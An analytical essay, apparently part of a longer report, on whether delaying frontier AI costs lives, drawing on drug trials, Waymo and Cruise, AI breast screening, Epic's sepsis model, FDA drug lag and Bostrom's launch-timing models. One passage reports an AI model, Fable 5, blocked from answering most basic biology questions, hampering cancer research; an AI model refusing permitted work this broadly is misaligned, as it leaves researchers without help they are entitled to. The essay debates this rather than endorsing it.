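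The drug nearest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion, and an FDA decision is due in early 2027. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two phase 3 trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients taking zasocitinib had at least a 90% improvement after 16 weeks. The rates were 5% and 4% for placebo and about 16% for an older pill, apremilast. In a later trial, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate for a rival drug, Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

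These are good results, but they are little help in estimating lives lost to delay. Psoriasis is miserable but seldom fatal, so zasocitinib would add almost nothing to p. It's also unclear how much AI contributed, because the company that discovered the drug used physics simulations as well as machine learning.

Rentosertib is closer to what Amodei has in mind. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* covers the early phase 2 trial that followed in China, in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. *TechBio 3.0 closes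 the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* reports that patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average, and that doctors consider about 80 a meaningful improvement.

That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is too short to learn whether they will live longer.

Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to a molecule ready for safety testing, instead of the usual three to five years. If these figures are right, AI saved between one and a half and three and a half years. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the industry reported them itself, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that a widely quoted timeline for an earlier AI-designed molecule left out the time spent building the AI. The saving also came before the trials in patients,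 which can take longer than the design.

None of this shows AI speeding up medicine tenfold, but it doesn't refute Amodei. He was writing about much stronger AI, and any drug now in phase 3 was developed with tools from several years ago. The trials support a modest p for today's methods but don't settle what p will be for future models.

### Emma Pierson's case for waiting

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has more reason than most people to want a fast cure for cancer. She carries a mutation that gives her a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40, and her mother developed the disease at 45. In June 2026, a few weeks after surgeons removed her ovaries, she published an essay in The Atlantic titled *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. She was responding to the prediction about cancer made by Amodei, who had been her mentor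 when she was a student.

Pierson doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon enough to bet her life on it. AI learns fastest in fields such as chess, where it can play endless games and see who wins, but doctors can't experiment freely on cancer patients. She also thinks scientists have hardly begun to use the AI they already have. Her own students now describe an analysis in plain English and let AI write the code, and one recently made a medical discovery with its help. She thinks AI will help against cancer and says she would cheer for more powerful systems if that were all they did, but she worries about everything else they will do. According to AI Brief's summary, *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she would accept a longer wait for medical progress to give society time to deal with the effects of AI on jobs, inequality, surveillance and war.

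Amodei had already addressed her point about data in his essay. He says powerful AI would design experiments, direct laboratory robots and invent new ways of measuring, as well as analyse the data we have. This would help with scarce data, but less with the years it takes to follow a patient.

One of Pierson's examples could also support the case for speed. She describes how Anthropic released its Fable 5 model but stopped it from answering most basic questions about biology, for fear that someone might use it to make biological weapons. This made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. An advocate of speed can argue that caution took the tool away from researchers, while Pierson sees it as evidence that institutions weren't ready for the release. Both interpretations are plausible, and an institution with more time to prepare might have blocked fewer harmless questions.

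A more serious objection is that Pierson can accept a risk for herself but not for other patients. Someone with months to live might choose differently, and her willingness to wait doesn't make his death matter less. Her essay does show that a person can take the harm from delay seriously, and even expect to bear some of it, without thinking that it settles whether to delay.

### Correcting a bad estimate

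Suppose a senator says that a six-month pause in training frontier models would kill 31 million people. His figure includes every death in the world over half a year. If the models could prevent only 10% of those deaths, the figure would be 3.1 million.

He has also left out the time hospitals need to adopt anything new. Whether a company trains a model this winter won't affect the survival of anyone now in intensive care. The pause can still lead to more deaths later, but if half of the benefits would have been slow to arrive for other reasons, and the delayed path catches up a little, patients might wait 0.15 years longer instead of 0.5. That would lower the estimate to 930,000 lives.

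Like the Townhall columnist, he may also have counted the benefits of existing tools. Rodriguez (2026) points out that a pause in training would leave those tools in use. If they account for a fifth of the benefit, excluding them lowers the estimate to about 740,000.

Finally, the senator assumes that AI never kills anyone. It might recommend the wrong dose, or help a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. If it caused one death for every ten it prevented, the pause would lead to a net loss of about 670,000 lives, not counting any risk of a catastrophe.

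The inputs here are invented, as the senator's are, and he may have good reasons for using higher ones. He could name the diseases he expects future models to cure, explain why existing models can't do it, and say when patients would get the treatment. That argument would be worth debating and might justify a figure in the millions.

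## What driverless cars, medical AI and drug approval show about delay

The senator had to invent his inputs because nobody can yet measure what future frontier models will cure. Driverless cars, hospital software and new drugs have longer records, so researchers have counted some of the harm from both waiting and haste.

### RAND's case against waiting for perfect cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many people would die if regulators waited for better driverless cars. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. For each year, the model adds deaths from human driving to deaths from driverless cars, and compares the total with the number of deaths if there were no driverless cars.

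RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures RAND examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and do 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070, 520,000 fewer than in the first future. Early deployment saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures, and over the near term in most of them.

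In the model, slightly safer driverless cars save few lives themselves. Their main value is that developers can use the miles they drive to make them very safe years earlier. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. By rough arithmetic, if driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer, they would save about 370 lives a year. If they did 80% of the driving and were 90% safer, they would save more than 26,000. If developers could make cars just as safe with a small fleet, waiting to sell them widely would lead to far fewer extra deaths.

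Something like this has happened. No company put RAND's slightly safer car on general sale in 2020. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Phoenix that year and added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the next four years. Its cars already have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, long before 2040. But they still account for a tiny share of American driving, so an advocate of faster deployment can reply that they have saved few lives so far.

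Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between the two policies. She didn't think regulators should approve any car that beats the average driver, because she worried that a crash involving even a fairly safe car could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband co-founded Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles, and said he had no influence on the work.

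RAND's model does not include the possibility of a catastrophe. If driverless cars turn out worse than expected, more people die in crashes, and officials can see this and respond. Anyone who applies RAND's conclusion to frontier AI is assuming that the failures of frontier AI would be similarly limited.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own researchers wrote the most detailed peer-reviewed study of its safety. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. It compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment. The largest reduction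 was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

In *Rise of the machines*, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that car insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provided an outside check on Waymo's study of its own cars. They studied 2021 to 2024, when driverless car companies had to report even trivial scrapes that most human drivers never mention, so they read each report and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless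 cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

Nobody can yet say how many deaths Waymo prevents. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three deaths over Waymo's entire mileage, which is too few for a useful comparison. That average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver gains less by taking a Waymo than it suggests.

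Even so, these figures allow a fairly good estimate of the harm from delay. Waymo has 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If it drove three million miles a week, a four-week shutdown would lead to about 37 more injury crashes, assuming its passengers went by ordinary car instead. If half of them took the train, the number would be lower.

### Cruise and the cost of haste

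Cruise, a Waymo competitor owned mostly by General Motors, is the usual example of haste causing delay. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked it to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres.

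The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In a statement quoted in techyes' *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety* (2023), Cruise said it deployed its cars "in an effort to save lives". The company soon stopped driverless service across the country, and its chief executive resigned. A year later it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

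Cruise's fast expansion was only part of its trouble. The company might have kept its permits if it had been open about the dragging, and General Motors also blamed the cost of the business and growing competition. The backlash was also narrower than Kalra had feared. A commentator quoted by techyes called the suspension "a line item veto, not a blanket AV policy", and Waymo continued to operate its cars.

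It's also unclear whether anyone died because Cruise withdrew its cars. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles that were serious enough to report to the police, but it had no mileage figures from which to calculate a crash rate. Without that rate, nobody can check whether the cars were saving lives.

California later took a more targeted approach with Waymo. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo had already tried to fix the problem after similar incidents in May. The company continued its service on surface streets (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The injury figures above cover only surface streets, so they were no evidence that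 the cars were safe on freeways, and the ban took away no benefit that researchers had measured.

However, taking a car off the road is easier than fixing it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that federal regulators are investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it.

Restricting a frontier model this precisely is harder. Officials can tell a freeway from a city street, but a cancer researcher and someone planning an attack might ask the same question about a virus. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 had this problem.

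### AI in breast screening

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the strongest evidence that AI improves diagnosis comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have tested it there in randomised trials. The best-known of these trials is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI).

Two radiologists normally read every scan in the Swedish programme. In the trial, researchers randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and gave the radiologists advice as they read.

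Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports clearer later results: 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, and false positives did not rise significantly.

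Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save lives, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which cause symptoms after a clear scan and before the next appointment. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that they make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and have a relatively poor prognosis. If AI were finding only harmless tumours, the number of interval cancers would not fall.

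In the trial's latest results, the women screened with AI had 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, with about 53,000 women in each group. That difference could easily be chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading, and it did. Screening with AI also caught 6.7 percentage points more of all cancers, a statistically significant difference.

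If a country that screens a million women a year put off adopting this software for one year, these figures suggest that screening would miss cancers in about 1,400 women that it would have found with AI support. Perhaps 200 more women would develop an interval cancer than if the software had been used, though the true difference could be zero. An advocate can fairly say that the delay would lead to later diagnoses, but not that it would kill 1,400 women, because the trial hasn't measured deaths.

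The MASAI trial is a weaker argument for faster frontier development, because it used a specialised program for reading mammograms. Even a newer version of that program may not help with interval cancers, which matter most. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions on past scans. The newer one gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, the figure was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one. A hospital that waited for the upgrade would have delayed the benefits of the older version and probably caught no more interval cancers.

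### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, can kill within hours, so an early warning could save many lives. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, offered them a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much evidence about whether it worked.

Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. According to Epic's documents, if we pick one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model would give the first patient the higher score 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

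Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At the alarm threshold the researchers tested, the model missed 67% of those cases, even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. About seven in eight alarms were for patients without sepsis. The harm from delay depends mostly on how many cases the model caught that doctors had missed, and it flagged only 183 patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time. If Epic's customers had waited a year for an independent test, they would have given up little and avoided many false alarms.

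Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before they use it. In 2022 it released an overhauled version with a more standard definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested the original version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time using predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have learned partly from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

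A better sepsis alarm may well save lives. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied another system, TREWS, at five hospitals, looking at patients with sepsis whom it flagged before treatment. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alarm a clinician confirmed within three hours. The study was not randomised, so clinicians who responded quickly may have given better care in other ways. But if the effect is real, a ban on all sepsis software would have led to more deaths, while a requirement for independent testing could have allowed TREWS and blocked Epic's first version.

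Wong's team could easily test Epic's model because the hospital already knew which patients had developed sepsis. But records of past cases can't show whether a new frontier model will discover a drug, or how its agents will behave in large groups.

### Drug lag and thalidomide

Economists were arguing about the cost of delay in FDA drug approval long before anyone proposed pausing AI. The argument began with the thalidomide disaster, which the FDA had mostly prevented in the United States.

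A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve the drug because she thought the safety evidence was inadequate. Few American babies were harmed, and most of those cases came from samples the manufacturer had given to doctors. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe.

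The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the new law did more harm than good. He used earlier trends to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and compared that with the actual number. New drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and he found little evidence that the law had kept many useless ones off the market. He also pointed out that Kelsey had blocked thalidomide under the old law, which already required evidence of safety.

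Something other than the law may have changed in the 1960s, which weakens this comparison. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the American rules. Over the decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the law slowed innovation, but that drugs were becoming harder to find anyway.

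Around the same time, William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, popularised the term "drug lag" for the extra years Americans waited for medicines already on sale in Britain. He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and caused dangerous scarring in the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The delay had protected Americans from those harms. Wardell was still partly right, because trials later showed that similar drugs, called beta blockers, prevent deaths after a heart attack, and the delay led to deaths by keeping good beta blockers out as well.

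Better evidence on speed comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. *Cost-benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is two and a half times the highest estimate of the harm. But reviews became faster mainly because the FDA had more reviewers, so this is stronger evidence for hiring more reviewers than for dropping tests.

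### Visible and invisible victims

Milton and Rose Friedman argued in *Free to Choose* (1980) that officials are too cautious about approving drugs because the victims of a dangerous drug are easier to identify than the victims of delay. The parents of a child injured by thalidomide know what to blame, and an official who approves a dangerous drug will see his name in the newspapers. But when a man dies of a heart attack two years before the FDA approves the drug that would have saved him, his family doesn't know to blame the delay, so they don't complain.

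This seems partly right, but victims of delay can become visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew which disease they had and which drugs they wanted, and the FDA sped up its procedures for life-threatening illnesses.

People harmed by a hasty approval can also be hard to identify. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart attacks are so common that hardly any of these patients could have known that Vioxx was the cause. Thalidomide's harm was easier to detect because the injuries it caused are otherwise so rare.

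The Friedmans' point gives us a reason to look for the people a delay would harm, but we can't use it to estimate how many there are. With frontier AI, we can't identify the people who might die in a future catastrophe any more than we can identify those a future cure might save.

### A test for claims that delay costs lives

These cases suggest that the humanitarian argument is strong when someone has measured the benefit, the possible harm is bounded, and we can reverse the deployment if it goes wrong.

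| Case | Has anyone measured the benefit? | How bad could the harm be? | Can we reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo on city streets | Yes for injuries, not yet for deaths | More crashes, perhaps from a fault that the whole fleet shares | Yes, almost at once |
| AI-supported breast screening | Yes for cancers found, not yet for deaths | Missed cancers and needless treatment | Yes, by going back to two readers |
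| Epic's first sepsis model | Not independently, before hospitals adopted it widely | Missed cases and wasted time | Yes, by switching it off |
| Thalidomide | Only as a sedative | Thousands of injured children | Sales could stop, but the injuries were permanent |
| The next frontier model | No | People disagree, and some expect a catastrophe | Only partly |

The last answer depends on how a company releases its model. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can switch it off, though this won't undo a cyberattack that has already happened. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, so there is no way to recall them all.

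A company could bring a frontier model closer to passing by releasing it in stages, as Waymo did by starting in one city. It could first give the model to a few hospitals or laboratories, measure what they achieve with it, and widen access as evidence comes in. This would work better for ordinary faults than for dangers that appear only when millions of people use a model, or that begin inside the company before release.

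A system that fails the test may still be worth deploying. Someone with months to live can reasonably take a drug that nobody has properly tested, because the expected benefit may be worth the risk. But that patient is mostly risking their own life, whereas a frontier model could harm people who never chose to use it.

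## Weighing lives lost to delay against the risk of catastrophe

In two papers on how much delay humanity should accept to avoid a catastrophe, Nick Bostrom gives almost opposite advice.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. He took the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist later. If humanity could last a billion years, a one-year delay wastes a billionth of the future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. That cut would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years.

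In his 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist. A ten-million-year delay would not help them, because they would all be dead within about 120 years. If superintelligence is their only chance of survival, some of them lose that chance with each year of delay, and Bostrom finds that moving fast is often best even when the risk of catastrophe is high.

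### Launching now or never

The simplest model in the 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, because world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, everyone would have the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and so would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

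If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it gives each person an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is better than 40 years if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

1 − x > 2.9%

x < 97.1%

So launching raises life expectancy even if it is 97% likely to kill everyone. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, compared with 40 years without launching.

Nearly all of this comes from the 1,400 figure. Bostrom also calculates the limit for an AI that adds only 20 years to the average life, and the same formula gives the limits for smaller gains.

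| Average years left after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 41 | 2.4% |
| 45 | 11.1% |
| 60 | 33.3% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% |

If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 66.7% for 60 years and 98.6% for 1,400.

The model compares launching with never launching, which hardly anyone in the pacing debate wants. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Amodei's proposals would delay it by much less than such a ban, so anyone who quotes the 97% figure against him is arguing against a proposal he didn't make.

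The risk x is the probability that AI kills everyone, which is a narrower outcome than AI escaping human control. Bostrom thinks some people might survive a launch that goes wrong, in which case we could tolerate a higher chance of losing control. But he assumes throughout that life after the launch would be worth living. If a failed launch could leave people alive but wretched, the acceptable risk would be lower.

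### Choosing when to launch

Bostrom's next model lets humanity wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fraction g, but some people die before they can benefit. In the paper's first appendix, the yearly death rate is m0 = 1/40 (2.5%) before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 (about 0.07%) after a successful one. If the risk today is p0, the best time to wait, in years, is

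t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

If this comes out negative, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. If safety work instead halves that 50% risk every year, the best wait is only 3.9 years, because the risk is soon so low that waiting longer gains little.

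The formula also implies that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r). This threshold is 3.4% if the risk halves every year, 18.6% if it falls by a tenth a year, and 69% if it falls by only 1% a year. When safety research makes so little progress, people die of other causes faster than the odds improve, so on this model it is better to accept a 69% chance of killing everyone than to keep waiting.

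Bostrom then changes how he values the years gained, starting with discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the further off they are. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year now. The 1,400 years are then worth only about 33, and the 40 years about 18, so the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the years we might gain more than the value of the years we might lose.

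A better life after the launch favours speed, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and safety improving by a tenth a year, waiting would still be better whenever the risk was above 34%, even if that life were infinitely good. People who die in a failed launch never get to live it, so its quality doesn't justify taking more risk than necessary. If the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting starts to favour speed too, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

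Finally, Bostrom allows for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, although they would live just as long on average as if they refused. He represents this by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics studies.

The table shows how much these choices matter. The waits are Bostrom's, and the limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

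| How we value the years | Highest risk at which launching now beats never | Best wait from 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | Best wait from 50% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8.1 months | Launch at once |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 29.1 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | 72% | Launch at once | Launch at once |
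| Both of these, and risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

The wait in the last column goes from zero to 29 years and back again, with no change in what AI can do or how dangerous it is. Even the version that sounds most cautious can lead to a launch at high risk. With all three adjustments and a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.4 years, when the chance of catastrophe is still 20.6%.

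In his more complex models, where safety work speeds up once the system exists and tests show how dangerous it is, the best plan is often to develop quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

### What a two-year delay has to achieve

Most real proposals are for a delay of a certain length, and for these we can use a simpler test. If we launch now, a person alive today survives the launch with probability 1 − p0. If we wait D years, they must first survive the wait, with a probability of about 1 − hD, where h is the yearly death rate. Then they must survive the launch, with probability 1 − p1, where p1 is the lower risk at that time. Waiting is better if

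(1 − hD) × (1 − p1) > 1 − p0

which we can rearrange as

p0 − p1 > hD × (1 − p1)

The left side is how much the delay reduces the risk. The right side is the share of people who die during the delay but would have survived the launch. The break-even risk reduction is the reduction that makes the two sides equal.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% now and the delay is two years. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so about 124 million, or 1.5%, would die during the delay. To make up for these deaths, the risk must fall to about 8.6%. If we launched at that lower risk, about 11 million of the 124 million would be expected to die in the catastrophe anyway. The 1.4-point cut in risk would save about 113 million people, which offsets the remaining deaths.

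With the death rate in Bostrom's appendix, the same delay looks much worse. At 1/40 a year, 5% of people die during the two years, and the risk must fall by about 4.7 points, to 5.3%. (His full formula also counts the time people live while they wait, which brings this down to about 4.5.)

The difference arises because he gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, whatever their age. This conveniently gives an average of 40 years left, but it implies about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. A constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years, so it greatly exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It also understates the harm of a very long delay, because it would leave about 5% of us still alive in 120 years.

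This also changes the best time to launch. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, Bostrom's death rate gives a wait of eight months, while a rate of 0.76% gives about eleven years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, roughly a decade, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The person-affecting view therefore favours speed much less often than his tables suggest. It still favours speed when the risk is low. For example, if the risk starts at 5% and falls at the same pace, the best time to launch is now at either death rate.

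Both break-even figures also assume that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as we launched it. In the baseline case of the earlier estimate, AI prevents one death in ten, and each year of delay makes patients wait 0.3 years longer. A two-year delay then leads to about 3.7 million deaths, and a far smaller reduction in risk would offset those deaths.

| Assumptions for a two-year delay, starting from a 10% risk | Break-even risk reduction |
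|---|---|
| Everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, and AI would end nearly all deaths at once | 4.7 points |
| Actual world death rate, and AI would end nearly all deaths at once | 1.4 points |
| Actual world death rate, AI prevents one death in ten, and its benefits reach patients slowly | 0.04 points |

Whether a two-year delay would reduce the risk that much depends on how quickly safety work progresses. If safety work cut the risk by a tenth each year, it would fall from 10% to 8.1%, which is enough to justify the delay in the second row but not the first. If it cut the risk by a twentieth each year, the risk would fall only to about 9%, and the delay would be justified only in the third row. If the risk were already below 1.5%, no amount of safety work could justify a two-year delay in the second row, because the delay itself would lead to more deaths than the launch.

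### The same delay if future people count

Someone who takes the impersonal view can use the same inequality, but h now stands mainly for the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity while we wait. Individual deaths matter much less in this calculation, because new people are born and the future goes on. If h were 0.1% a year, a two-year delay would need to lower a 10% risk from AI by only about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

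Waiting carries its own risk of catastrophe, so the impersonal view doesn't always favour it. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that superintelligence could protect us from most other dangers, such as engineered diseases, and that delaying it leaves us exposed to them for longer. Delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined, and to raise the total if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

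Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, examined the same trade-off and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. That is well below 97%, but high enough to worry anyone who thinks only a negligible risk is acceptable. Binder also concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should. Teaching them safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk, presumably because the techniques could make a system safe enough for them to launch but still too dangerous for everyone else.

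Economic growth might shorten the dangerous period as well. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggested that we can already build weapons capable of ending civilisation but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then improve humanity's long-run chances of survival even if it raised the risk for a while. This depends on people spending their new wealth on safety.

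### Objections to counting only people now alive

Many readers knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, and the 2026 paper shocked some of them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström cares about future generations, and he objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's calculations give this concern no weight. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, argued that if every earlier generation had followed the same reasoning and been willing to stake everything on a slim chance of immortality, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

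Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, but that it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that we should find out what each part implies. He also said that governments are closer to benefiting their current citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. The commenter pointed to nuclear waste, which officials plan to contain for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on such things than on amenities for people alive now, and leave large debts to future generations.

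This shows that people give the future less weight, but the person-affecting view gives it none. Even a small weight can make a large difference. Suppose 8.2 trillion people might live after us, and we count each as a thousandth of a person alive today. Together they would count as much as everyone now alive, and the break-even reduction for the two-year delay would halve, from 1.4 points to 0.7.

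People may also not want the gamble for themselves. Häggström doubts that the average person, offered a life of a thousand years, would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Bostrom adjusts for risk aversion to account for this, but only mildly. Someone that risk-averse would refuse the coin toss but accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the value of their remaining life. Many people would surely refuse that too.

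Bostrom notes that people can misunderstand their own interests, or give the answer they think is respectable. Häggström expects this reply and calls it paternalism. He isn't against all paternalism, but he rejects it when it has a 95% chance of killing the people it is supposed to help, and he wants most of the world's population to consent first. Jan Kulveit similarly objected on LessWrong that the comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds.

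How much risk is worth accepting depends on how long a person has left to live. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with five years left would gain on average from a launch if the risk of a fatal catastrophe were below 80%, while for a child with 70 years left the limit is 22%. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. He argues that if we give priority to the worst off, we should launch sooner. He also thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but those grandchildren would want to hurry for theirs.

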